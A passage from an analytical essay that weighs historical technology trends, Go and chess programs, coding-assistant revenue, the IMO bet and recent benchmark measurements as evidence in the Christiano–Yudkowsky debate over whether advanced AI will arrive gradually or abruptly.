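The atomic bomb is also Korzekwa's clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thinks that without those pressures they would probably have first built a test device that was useless as a weapon. It might have been too big for any aircraft to carry, though it could still have been powerful, because a chain reaction that works at all releases a great deal of energy. Korzekwa applies this to AI, saying that a multi-billion-dollar government effort could make even a first version dangerous.

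The study also found that progress tends to speed up after a first version appears, which fits the gradualist view less well. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the laser arrived in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years, a billionfold gain. Surgeons were operating on eyes with lasers within 18 months of the first one. Cotra's third step, the long period of investment before a technology matters, lasted decades for aeroplanes but less than two years for this use of the laser. If AI is more like the laser, a weak first version would give little warning.

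Korzekwa did not test these patterns rigorously. Most of the cases were included because someone had suggested them as jumps, which favours technologies with a distinct first version. Korzekwa estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one of the study's claims is mostly wrong. The claim that progress speeds up is among the less reliable. Computer hardware is a counterexample, since its performance kept rising smoothly while engineers replaced the underlying technology several times.

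## Moore's law and steady progress in large industries

Computer hardware, the counterexample to Korzekwa's pattern, is close to the centre of Christiano's view. In the 21 September exchange that Christiano and colleagues published, he used modern semiconductors as a standard for how predictable AI research was becoming. He said that more and more people could see the roadmap for AI. It was "not yet quite as clear as in semiconductors", but he thought this was only because AI was a smaller field. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't imagined there was a roadmap to AGI, and asked whether Christiano had one that put AGI thirty years away.

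### Innovation and industry

Yudkowsky asked whether AGI is more like an innovation or more like a performance measure for an entire large industry, and Christiano accepted the contrast. Christiano used "innovation" to mean an advance that took little work compared with what people had already put into the problem.

Yudkowsky tested this definition with a hypothetical example in the 24 September conversation that Christiano and colleagues published. A hundred startups have $10 billion between them, and one of them, with $100 million, finds a method ten times as efficient as anyone else's. One could credit the method to that startup's small effort or to the whole $10 billion. Christiano called it an innovation because the startup's own work was small.

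In an industry, many people each add a little, and the gains are roughly in line with the spending. Christiano told Yudkowsky that, as a rule of thumb, he was surprised when research produced something worth far more than it had cost. He was not surprised when research produced much less than its cost, or when an example chosen because it had worked well showed a tenfold return.

### The argument from investment

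Christiano's argument starts from the claim that people invest where they expect high returns. In a 2018 essay, he applied this to the last months before powerful AI. He argued that if someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could almost certainly have spent half as much on an AI that could transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

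Heavy investment uses up the easy gains. Christiano expected individual AI projects to leap forward all the time, for instance when somebody tells a struggling team about a standard trick, but the best projects already use those tricks. A team that is large compared with all earlier efforts can still make giant improvements, while a small team needs luck or unusual ability. He guessed that by 2021 the best new idea in machine translation would reduce the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten compared with rival methods, and by less than a factor of two by the time AI could transform the world. He warned that he knew very little about translation.

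The gains that remain are small and numerous, so they add up to steady progress. Suppose a field makes *n* independent improvements a year, and measure each one by the logarithm of the factor by which it raises performance. If these logarithms average *μ*, with a standard deviation of *σ*, the year's total averages *nμ* and has a standard deviation of *σ*√*n*. Therefore

relative variation of the yearly total = *σ* ÷ (*μ*√*n*)

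If the standard deviation of improvement sizes equals their mean, total progress varies from year to year by about 50 percent in a field with four improvements a year and by about 5 percent in a field with 400. The calculation fails if the improvements are so unequal that the largest outweighs all the rest. Shulman thought the historical record showed that they are not that unequal. He said the law of large numbers has worked well as a first approximation in fields with thousands or millions of contributors, including past computer science. Yudkowsky expected AGI to need at least one more big insight and perhaps two to four. Averaging does little to smooth progress that depends on so few insights.

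Finally, Christiano argued that AI was becoming an industry of this kind. He put research spending in 2021 at around $100 billion a year for computer hardware and $10 billion for AI, far short of the trillions he eventually expected. His view also depended on a gradual rise. If the field went from $100 billion of research in its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view. Spending has grown quickly since then, but more slowly than that. Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon are expected to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). These are capital budgets rather than research budgets, but most of the increase is for AI.

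Yudkowsky disputed the claim about investors. In September 2021 markets were falling on news about Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property company, and he had read about its troubles several weeks earlier. He argued that if investors acted promptly on foreseeable news, prices should have moved earlier and more smoothly. Since financial markets have far more participants than the semiconductor industry and are much easier to enter, he saw no reason to expect firms to be better at foreseeing the profits from half-finished AI. Christiano pointed out that the American market had dropped only 1.5 percent over a weekend, after drifting down 2.5 percent in the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings in the shares most closely tied to Evergrande.

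Yudkowsky imagined that a trillion dollars could go into AI research and still miss the important idea, with the decisive system starting as an odd prototype outside the main effort, as the first nuclear pile was a small part of all military research. Christiano doubted that this could happen in AI. Anything that helped with general problem-solving should also help with the tasks people already use AI for, so the people working on those tasks would have found it. The dispute therefore depends less on how smoothly investment grows than on whether AGI will come from improving the products that companies already work on.

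### Moore's law

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Engineers kept this up mainly by shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip of 2022, has about 80 billion, which works out to one doubling every two years for half a century. Part of this growth came from making bigger chips, since the H100 has nearly seventy times the area of the 4004. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 2.7 years.

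Moore's law is a good example of what Christiano meant by an industry, because much of the work was planned. From the 1990s until 2016, chipmakers published shared roadmaps so that suppliers knew years ahead what each new generation of chips would need. The companies treated the trend as a target and spent what was needed to meet it. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This strongly supports Christiano's claim that heavy investment uses up the easy gains. It also means that progress stayed steady partly because the effort behind it kept rising, and a field with no such target might progress less evenly.

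Yudkowsky accepted the trend itself, and said that if Christiano predicted that Moore's law would hold for another three years, he would predict the same. He objected to drawing conclusions about other things from it. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extended the graph of computing power into the next century in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations a second, and that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky said Moravec was right about the computing power but wrong about everything he derived from it, because the arrival of AI also depended on algorithms, for which Moravec had no curve. Christiano read the book as forecasting humanlike machines in about 2030, which would make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of the time, even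 judged by Yudkowsky's own expectations. They looked up the passage and still disagreed about which of the two dates Moravec had meant.

Moore's law has slowed. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, began mass production of its latest generation in late 2025, three years after the previous one. By TSMC's own figures, the new generation fits only about 15 to 20 percent more transistors into the same area for a typical mix of circuits. Designers now reach higher transistor counts by joining several chips in one package, as Nvidia did in 2024 with a product of 208 billion transistors. Progress in memory has slowed too. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* reports that the price of a gigabyte of DRAM, a computer's working memory, fell about tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, but much more slowly after 2010. The price rose sharply in late 2025 as AI data centres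 bought up the supply. A forecast of memory prices that extended the old trend from 2010 would have been far off, even though no breakthrough or disaster caused the change.

### Breakthroughs under a smooth line

Steady overall progress can come from separate breakthroughs, each arriving in time to replace a technology that is nearing its limits. Yudkowsky associated this idea with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in whose work the graphs stay on track because "technologies hop new modes as needed". He asked Christiano how Christiano's view differed from a claim that AGI needed no further innovations. Christiano answered by explaining what he meant by innovation. His view allowed for many new ideas, as long as finding each one took work in proportion to what it delivered.

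In a comment on the long conversation that Christiano and colleagues published, Nuño Sempere listed about fifty technologies and judged whether each had involved a jump. Sempere marked the transistor as a possible big jump, probably with the MOSFET. Bell Labs engineers first built this type of transistor in 1959, and almost every modern chip uses it. Sempere's reason was that the MOSFET was the first transistor that could go into integrated circuits and that it started Moore's law. But the earliest integrated circuits used an older type, the bipolar transistor, and chips made with MOSFETs went on sale only in 1964.

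One reply pointed out that the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than the bipolar transistor and gained its size advantage over decades. Another cited the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), whose data on computations per dollar show almost no change in pace around 1959.

The objection is right about 1959, but this is weak evidence because nobody was building computers out of MOSFETs that year. Nobody, including Yudkowsky, should expect the invention to have immediately changed how much computing a dollar bought. Any change would have appeared from about 1970, when companies began selling memory chips and microprocessors made with MOSFETs. The graph also can't show what would have happened without the MOSFET. If bipolar chips had reached their limits in the 1970s, the straight line depended on that one invention.

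When one technology replaces another, the best available performance often doesn't jump. If the new device starts out worse than the old one, customers switch only once it performs as well, so there is no jump at the switch, although performance may improve faster afterward. Aeroplanes did produce a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings, because their range was too short for the crossing until they were already four times as fast as ships.

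Nordhaus also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic computers began to replace mechanical calculators. Companies had been selling calculating machines to offices for decades, but armies funded much of the early work on electronic machines, to calculate the paths of shells and break codes. This looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of a prototype developed outside the main industry. It also partly fits Christiano's view, since the first machines were expensive and unreliable, and the break was a lasting change in the rate of progress whose effects took decades to spread.

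Yudkowsky thought world output was the best example of a total that stays smooth whatever happens inside it, and one of the few smooth graphs that nobody needed to handpick. It adds up more small things than almost any other measure, and production passes through many stages, so a leap at one stage is soon limited by a bottleneck at the next. He reasoned that if computer manufacturing made up 2.5 percent of the world economy and then quadrupled, world output would rise by only 7.5 percent, even though the increase could be part of an AI's runaway growth. This gave him another reason, besides slow regulators, to expect no warning from economic statistics. Christiano expected a visible change, with hardware, software and the research behind them reaching 10 or 20 percent of output before AI took over its own improvement.

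### Testing the investment premise

Yudkowsky's complaint that people who like smooth graphs can find industries to match has a partial answer in studies that look at many industries at once. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the costs of 53 technologies over time. They treated each cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost falls by a fixed amount every year, plus or minus a random shock. If the shocks have standard deviation *K* and somebody estimates the drift from *m* past years, then in the simplest version of the model

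typical error *τ* years ahead = *K* × √(*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

With yearly shocks of 10 percent and 20 years of data, a ten-year forecast will typically miss by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Farmer and Lafond then made forecasts using only the data available at past dates and compared them with what happened. After they scaled the errors for each technology's volatility, the errors from very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. That would be unlikely if big jumps in cost were common.

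This supports Christiano's expectation of smoothness on the measure that buyers care about most. But a technology could enter the data only after it had been on sale for years, which leaves out the early period when Yudkowsky expects the trouble. The model is also less reassuring than a straight line on a graph, because in a random walk each shock permanently shifts the forecast.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of effort. *Statistical basis for predicting technological progress* (2013), an earlier paper by Farmer, Béla Nagy and colleagues, compared several forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, on which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles, gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did nearly as well. Production usually grows exponentially, so the two formulas give almost the same answer, and it is hard to separate the effect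 of accumulated effort from that of time. Falling costs also raise production, so each affects the other.

The AI Impacts survey found no large jumps on measures of product performance, which tends to support the cost studies, but it included only six such trends. Grace left open whether effort makes progress smoother. Settling that would require knowing how many people worked on each trend, and how much they spent, before any jump occurred.

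Superconductors are an awkward case for Christiano because the 1987 jump, equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate, came after decades of searching. A gradualist can reply that hardly anybody had tried ceramics, so the part of the field that jumped was not crowded. Yudkowsky would accept that description. It makes the investment argument harder to apply in advance, because a field can look crowded even when researchers have neglected the part where a jump is possible.

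### Leaders in crowded industries

Yudkowsky also doubted that heavy competition keeps rivals level. In his commentary on the 2018 essay, he argued that one company could pull ahead even if the path to AGI were as well marked as a chipmaker's roadmap. Chipmakers compete to invest billions, he wrote, yet TSMC had an advantage its competitors lacked, and Intel had one before it. Christiano agreed that a company could still pull ahead in such an industry, but thought it would be hard.

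In a discussion on 14 September 2021, Christiano said that Nvidia was so far ahead that it was selling its graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, for ten times what they cost to make. Yudkowsky called this "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Christiano replied that the lead had not been very valuable in the past, since Nvidia had sold few chips for anything but games. Now that the market was growing, he expected competitors to catch up, and he thought Google had already done so quickly with its own chips. He forecast that the markup would shrink, that customers would eventually move away from graphics processors, and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, with TSMC as the comparison. He admitted that he had lost the same bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50 percent and Nvidia's rose 70 percent. Yudkowsky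 made no forecast but said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market.

The markup has not eroded as Christiano expected. In the autumn of 2021 Nvidia had quarterly revenue of about $7.1 billion and kept about 35 cents of each dollar as profit. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion for the latest quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centres, and a net profit of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of each dollar. These figures don't measure the markup on a single chip, which may have fallen below tenfold, and Nvidia now sells a more profitable mix of products than it did in 2021. But a company whose prices competitors had forced down would not keep more than half its revenue as profit. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price was roughly eight times its level on the day of the forecast, while TSMC's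 was about two and a half times its level. Christiano set no date for customers to switch away from graphics processors, so that part of the forecast remains open.

The money to be made grew about sixteenfold in five years, and the leader's share of each dollar went up. This is evidence against the claim that high returns quickly draw in enough competitors to remove a lead. It is weaker evidence about jumps, since a company can dominate a market while its products improve steadily. Shulman, who shared much of Christiano's view, had said that ordinary economic data should lead one to expect this. In technology markets a few firms usually lead, one is often clearly dominant, and the best products are months to a few years ahead of the rest. He said he had long argued this point with Hanson, who expected AI companies to be more evenly matched.

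## Chess, Go and later AI systems as precedents

Programs that play games, recognise images and prove theorems are much more like advanced AI than computer chips or aeroplanes are. Yudkowsky listed AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as sudden advances. Christiano thought AlphaGo had looked sudden mainly because few people worked on Go before DeepMind. In 2021 both also made forecasts about AI itself, and the dates for several of these have now passed.

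### Chess and image recognition

One of the two AI trends in the AI Impacts survey is the rating of the best chess program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, this rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, and its only notable departure from steady progress was a four-year jump in 2008.

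The list covers programs that run on ordinary computers. It leaves out Deep Blue, the special IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaZero, so it can't test Yudkowsky's guess about chess. He expected the trend to steepen for Deep Blue, level off, and steepen again for DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. AlphaZero's public match gives some idea of its lead. In December 2017 it scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of *d* points means

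odds in favour of the stronger player = 10^(*d* ÷ 400)

AlphaZero's score of 64 percent against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The best programs on the Swedish rating list had gained roughly 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was about two years ahead, or less if Stockfish's developers were right to complain about the match conditions.

The other trend is the error rate of the winning program in ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the 2012 winner, was less than ten years ahead of the trend, but only two earlier contests were available for comparison. The best program mislabelled 28.2 percent of the images in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, and AlexNet mislabelled about 16 percent. If the trend is a straight line, AlexNet was about three years ahead, and even a perfect program would have been slightly less than ten years ahead.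 If it is exponential, AlexNet was about four years ahead, and a program would have needed an error rate below 10 percent to be ten years ahead. AlexNet may still have been an unusual advance, but two contests are too few to show how unusual.

### Christiano's estimate for Go

On 21 September 2021, in the exchange published by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano first measured progress in Go in "stones", the extra pieces a weaker player places on the board before a game to even it up. A gap of one amateur rank is worth about one stone. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015 was four or five stones better than the best program of 2012, which Christiano took to be close to the trend. Later versions went seven to ten stones beyond it. He thought extra computing power explained about three of these, and estimated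 that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of the trend.

Yudkowsky distrusted the unit used to measure progress. He asked how the history of chess would look if people measured it in pawn handicaps, and whether professional Go players were close in strength or only seemed close when measured in handicap stones. He argued that someone looking back could always find a unit that made the past seem predictable. He also thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap.

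Christiano answered that by a stone he meant a fixed gap on the Elo scale, which DeepMind had put at 230 points. He said the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, so nobody could have designed it to make AlphaGo look normal. But the jump grew when he recalculated it in Elo points. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year before DeepMind, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so AlphaZero was 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play and something for inflated ratings, which left seven to nine years, but settled on about ten as his best guess.

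Ratings may be inflated at this scale. By the formula above, a lead of 3,200 points means odds of a hundred million to one, which no match could confirm. DeepMind calculated its ratings from games between programs closer in strength and added the gaps together, so small errors can accumulate.

The system Christiano called AlphaZero was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind described in October 2017. DeepMind's paper also rates three earlier versions. Applying Christiano's method to all four, without his corrections, gives the following rough figures.

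| Version | Year | Elo rating | Progress since 2012, in years at the old rate | Years ahead of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | 2015 | 3,144 | 6 | 3 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 2016 | 3,739 | 9 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | 4,858 | 14 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 5,185 | 16 | 11 |

The lead built up over two years, and no version was ten years ahead of the one before it. If DeepMind had kept the first three versions secret, the fourth would have looked like a single jump of more than a decade. This supports Yudkowsky's worry about powerful prototypes inside laboratories, although DeepMind published its progress as it went.

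### Little effort and little warning

Christiano was not very troubled by a ten-year lead in Go because so little work had been done on it. Zen, one of the best earlier programs, was mostly the work of one programmer. On 14 September, he and Yudkowsky discussed what happens when a large laboratory takes over such a problem, and Christiano said that a jump like AlphaGo is the normal result. Preventing one would require a field that was already crowded, but not trillions of dollars of earlier investment.

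Chess supports his view. The same DeepMind method was about two years ahead of the trend in chess, where companies and hobbyists had competed for decades, and about ten years ahead in Go. The comparison is imperfect because top chess programs draw most of their games, which compresses the differences in their ratings.

Yudkowsky replied that other companies were investing billions in better software at the time, but this did not help them match AlphaGo because no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computers was trying to build a similar system. He expected the decisive advance in AI to come from a similarly neglected area. He noted that AlphaGo added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. He considered AlphaFold 2 a similar case, and Christiano accepted it as some evidence against his own view, though not much.

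They also disagreed about whether people could have seen AlphaGo coming. Christiano thought it was easy to foresee from a paper in which researchers had trained a neural network to choose Go moves. Yudkowsky did not remember anybody announcing a year ahead that programs were about to beat the top professionals, and asked whether Christiano had predicted it. Yudkowsky hadn't predicted it himself. He remembered that skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo a 20 percent chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed. But forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open put the chance at 65 percent on the eve of the match.

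### Ideas worth more than four times the computing power

Christiano's most specific test was whether, within a few years, any single clever idea would still help as much as quadrupling the computing power. He doubted that one would. On 24 September Yudkowsky asked whether transformers would have passed that test when they appeared in 2017. According to the transcript published by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano looked up the results and estimated that transformers had reduced training computation by a factor of about 100 for English–German translation and 10 for English–French. He was surprised by how large the reductions were and counted them as evidence against his view.

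Yudkowsky suggested getting somebody to check the numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the original transformer paper, reports that the smaller transformer beat the best earlier English–German result with about a twentieth of the computation. But that earlier result came from several models working together, and the best earlier single model had used about six times as much computation as the transformer. For English–French, the ratios were about fifty for the combined models and five for the single model. The transformer therefore passed the fourfold test, but only narrowly when compared with single models.

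The test is hard to apply to newer systems. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the necessary data for expensive models. He also expected old methods to stop improving at some point, so that no amount of computing would let them catch up with newer ones. Nobody is likely to pay for an enormous model of an outdated kind to check this.

There is some evidence that cheap ideas can be worth more than a fourfold increase in training computation, as Yudkowsky expected. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied ways of improving a language model after its main training, such as teaching it to use tools or to write out its reasoning. They calculated that, for most of these techniques, getting the same gain from extra training would have taken more than five times the computation, and for some more than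 twenty times. The gains usually applied only to particular kinds of task.

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering. It solved 83 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics Olympiad, compared with 13 percent for the company's previous model. Part of the gain came from using much more computation on each answer. OpenAI's lead was short, since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

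Progress looks smoother when all the ideas are added together. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. This is the kind of steady progress Christiano described, but it is faster than he forecast, since he expected the computation needed for most tasks to fall by less than half each year. He could still be right, because the estimate ranges from five to fourteen months per halving.

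Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what GPT-3's successors would need. Christiano thought that larger versions of the same design, perhaps with a different training goal, would be enough to fix its failures to understand what was going on. Yudkowsky expected this to take a major new design. As far as companies have disclosed, the leading language models are still transformers, which favours Christiano. But using trial and error to train them to reason was a bigger change than adding layers, and Christiano's mention of a different training goal was vague enough to include it.

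### The income of coding assistants

Codex was an OpenAI model that wrote computer code. In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano considered it an impressive demonstration that wasn't yet useful. He guessed that its income would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He thought he might bet on "literally anything else but that" against Christiano's forecast, but they never agreed on terms.

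Yudkowsky would have won. In June 2022, GitHub began selling Copilot, an assistant based on Codex, for $10 a month. By October 2023 it had more than a million paying users, who would bring in about $120 million a year at that price. Christiano's curve starts from $10 million in 2022 and reaches $20 million in 2023 and $80 million in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after general release, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026.

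The forecast was wrong about the size and speed of the growth, but the order of events was closer to what Christiano described. People paid for a weak product first, and a series of better ones followed. Claude Code's revenue rose very abruptly, though it used models Anthropic was already selling to other makers of coding tools. Christiano had allowed for this, saying that usefulness would rise smoothly in steps whose size depended on when companies chose to release something. He also said that if a system could end the world out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should appear out of nowhere too. No coding assistant has come close to that. Yudkowsky did not expect one to, given his view of regulation, although he considered coding one of the less regulated fields.

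### The Mathematical Olympiad

The two men made their clearest bet in late 2021, in the comments under the published transcript of 14 September. They discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six very hard problems for secondary-school students. Forecasts on the site Metaculus then put the chance of this happening by 2025 at about 8 percent, with a median date of 2039.

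Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025 at 16 percent or more. Christiano started at about 1 percent for 2024 and under 4 percent for the end of 2025, then moved to 8 percent after noticing from past papers that four correct answers were sometimes enough for gold. He also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. He set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The hardest problem would normally be the sixth, but the third would count instead if the sixth was geometry, or if the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra.

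In July 2024 two Google DeepMind programs solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points, one short of gold, but took up to three days on some problems. They solved the sixth problem, which only five human contestants managed. But because the sixth problem was algebra and the third was combinatorics, Christiano's rule counted the third as the hardest, and the programs failed to solve it.

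In July 2025 an OpenAI model and a Google DeepMind model each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad within the contestants' time limit. Each scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won the bet on the medal. Both models failed on the sixth problem, which was combinatorics and counted as the hardest. Christiano had given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

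Two details of the terms might have caused trouble. The first was the deadline, which both men had initially put at the end of 2025, while the later terms referred to an AI built before that year's contest. Christiano discussed the difference on a prediction-market page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, but the models that won gold in July met both deadlines. The second was the form of the proofs. The men's comments referred to an existing challenge that asked for computer-checkable proofs, but the two winning models wrote theirs in English. Later that month the start-up Harmonic published computer-checked solutions to five of the problems.

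Yudkowsky's probability was about twice Christiano's, so the result roughly doubles the odds of his view relative to Christiano's. This is equivalent to the one bit of credit that Christiano had said in advance he would give Yudkowsky. Christiano also expected to raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. He expected to raise the second because a win would suggest that AI progress is limited more by engineering effort and social factors than by gradual scaling.

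A gold medal in 2025 is also consistent with progress that is smooth but faster than Christiano expected. The programs' public results improved from silver to gold in a year. A jump from solving no problems to solving five would have been stronger evidence of abrupt progress.

### Crossing the human range

Yudkowsky was fairly willing to defend one general forecast, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a skill to surpassing the best humans at it. Chess programs took decades to do this. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, they had entered the human range by 1957, but the best one overtook the highest human rating only in 2006.

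Progress in mathematics was much faster. In early 2021 the best language models solved under 7 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of secondary-school competition problems. Cotra suggested in September 2021 that Yudkowsky bet on an upward break in this trend, but he declined because he thought Christiano might forecast the same numbers. Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, had already paid professional forecasters to predict the scores, and they expected about 13 percent by June 2022. The actual score that month was 50 percent, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), and three years later AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

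This only slightly favours Yudkowsky's forecast, because Christiano had also said that such crossings would take years instead of decades. It is stronger evidence against Christiano's statement a week earlier that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks. The model that scored 50 percent was Google's Minerva, a very large language model with extra training on scientific text. Minerva combined greater size with several known techniques, so the break in the trend did not come from a single secret idea.

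In comments from late 2021, Christiano also gave a quick median guess that in five years programs would solve about a tenth of the problems considered for the Olympiad, excluding geometry and some inequalities. By October 2026 AI had reached a similar rate on research problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

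### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came in the same wave, before sustained world economic growth of 7 percent a year. Christiano had given that order of events a one-in-three chance, though he said two days after making the estimate that it would not surprise him. He did not know when AI would learn formal mathematics relative to other useful skills. He guessed somewhere in the middle, but AI's success at board games made him think it might come earlier.

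The proof shows that AI abilities can be far ahead of their economic effects, as Yudkowsky expected. But a gradualist can reply that few people had spent much money on AI for mathematics, so Christiano would expect large jumps there. The Olympiad and Riemann results should not count as two separate pieces of evidence for Yudkowsky, since both depend on AI becoming good at mathematics sooner than most people expected.

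### Measurements of trend breaks in 2025 and 2026

The research organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, counting length as the time a skilled person needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in 2024. The best model of February 2025 could complete tasks of slightly under an hour. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours, though the estimate was very uncertain. The seven-month trend would have reached that length about eight months later.

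By the AI Impacts measure, eight months is a tiny jump, but the measure is a poor fit for a trend this fast. Even a moderate discontinuity requires a jump of ten years' progress, which is a factor of about 145,000 at one doubling every seven months. A model would have to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take about seventy years of full-time work. Somebody could build an AI able to replace a whole research team without any ten-year jump appearing on the graph. METR's results therefore support Christiano's claim that progress follows trends, but they are much weaker evidence that the world will have time to adjust.

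Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index. In December 2025 it found that the best score had risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The speedup began at about the time that models like o1 started to appear. Scores rose faster but did not jump, which fits Christiano's expectation that progress will speed up. It also fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a new method can make a trend steeper.

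The sharpest break is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder on LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were solved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for one year was four. If the number of solved problems is the metric and the six months count as a single step, this is a jump of more than 33 years, well above any in the survey's two AI trends. However, it is closer to a change of pace, since the solutions came one after another and Olympiad medals had given a year or two of warning. The new rate of 64 a year also can't last long, because the list has only 100 problems.

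Christiano and Yudkowsky cared most about AI that speeds up AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, models go from half the best expert's efficiency to twice it in six months. Christiano had expected doubling times to shorten from a year to six months and then three only after AI took over its own improvement. But he meant the total output of AI research, which also depends on computing power, engineering and the time experiments take. That total could be doubling much more slowly than this one skill, which has been measured for less than a year.

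## Which past cases are comparable to advanced AI

Chess programs and language models are natural precedents for advanced AI, but most of the AI Impacts survey covers cases like ships, bridges and siege guns, which are not. Bensinger explained his doubts about such cases by imagining two universes. In one, researchers could find an algorithm, unlike any current method, that reasons about science as well as a person does without enormous computing power. In the other, no such algorithm exists. He saw no reason why ship sizes, bridge lengths, explosive yields or world output should jump more often in the first. If they would not, the record of such jumps can't show whether the algorithm exists in our universe.

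Yudkowsky strongly agreed. He said he had discussed ships only in the hope of understanding how Christiano and Shulman thought, and that he did not believe bridge lengths or atomic weapons had anything to do with AI. He imagined the two of them at the dawn of the hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, studying how high different animals fly to work out whether a species would ever leave the atmosphere. They could measure every bird correctly without learning anything about spacecraft.

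Yudkowsky did not base his view on the Wright Flyer or the atomic bomb. He brought them up to answer people who relied on history, and his own theory was that AGI would mostly be like AGI. A gradualist who explains away both examples has removed two objections to gradualism but has not addressed Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting an abrupt takeoff.

### What bridges might have in common with AI

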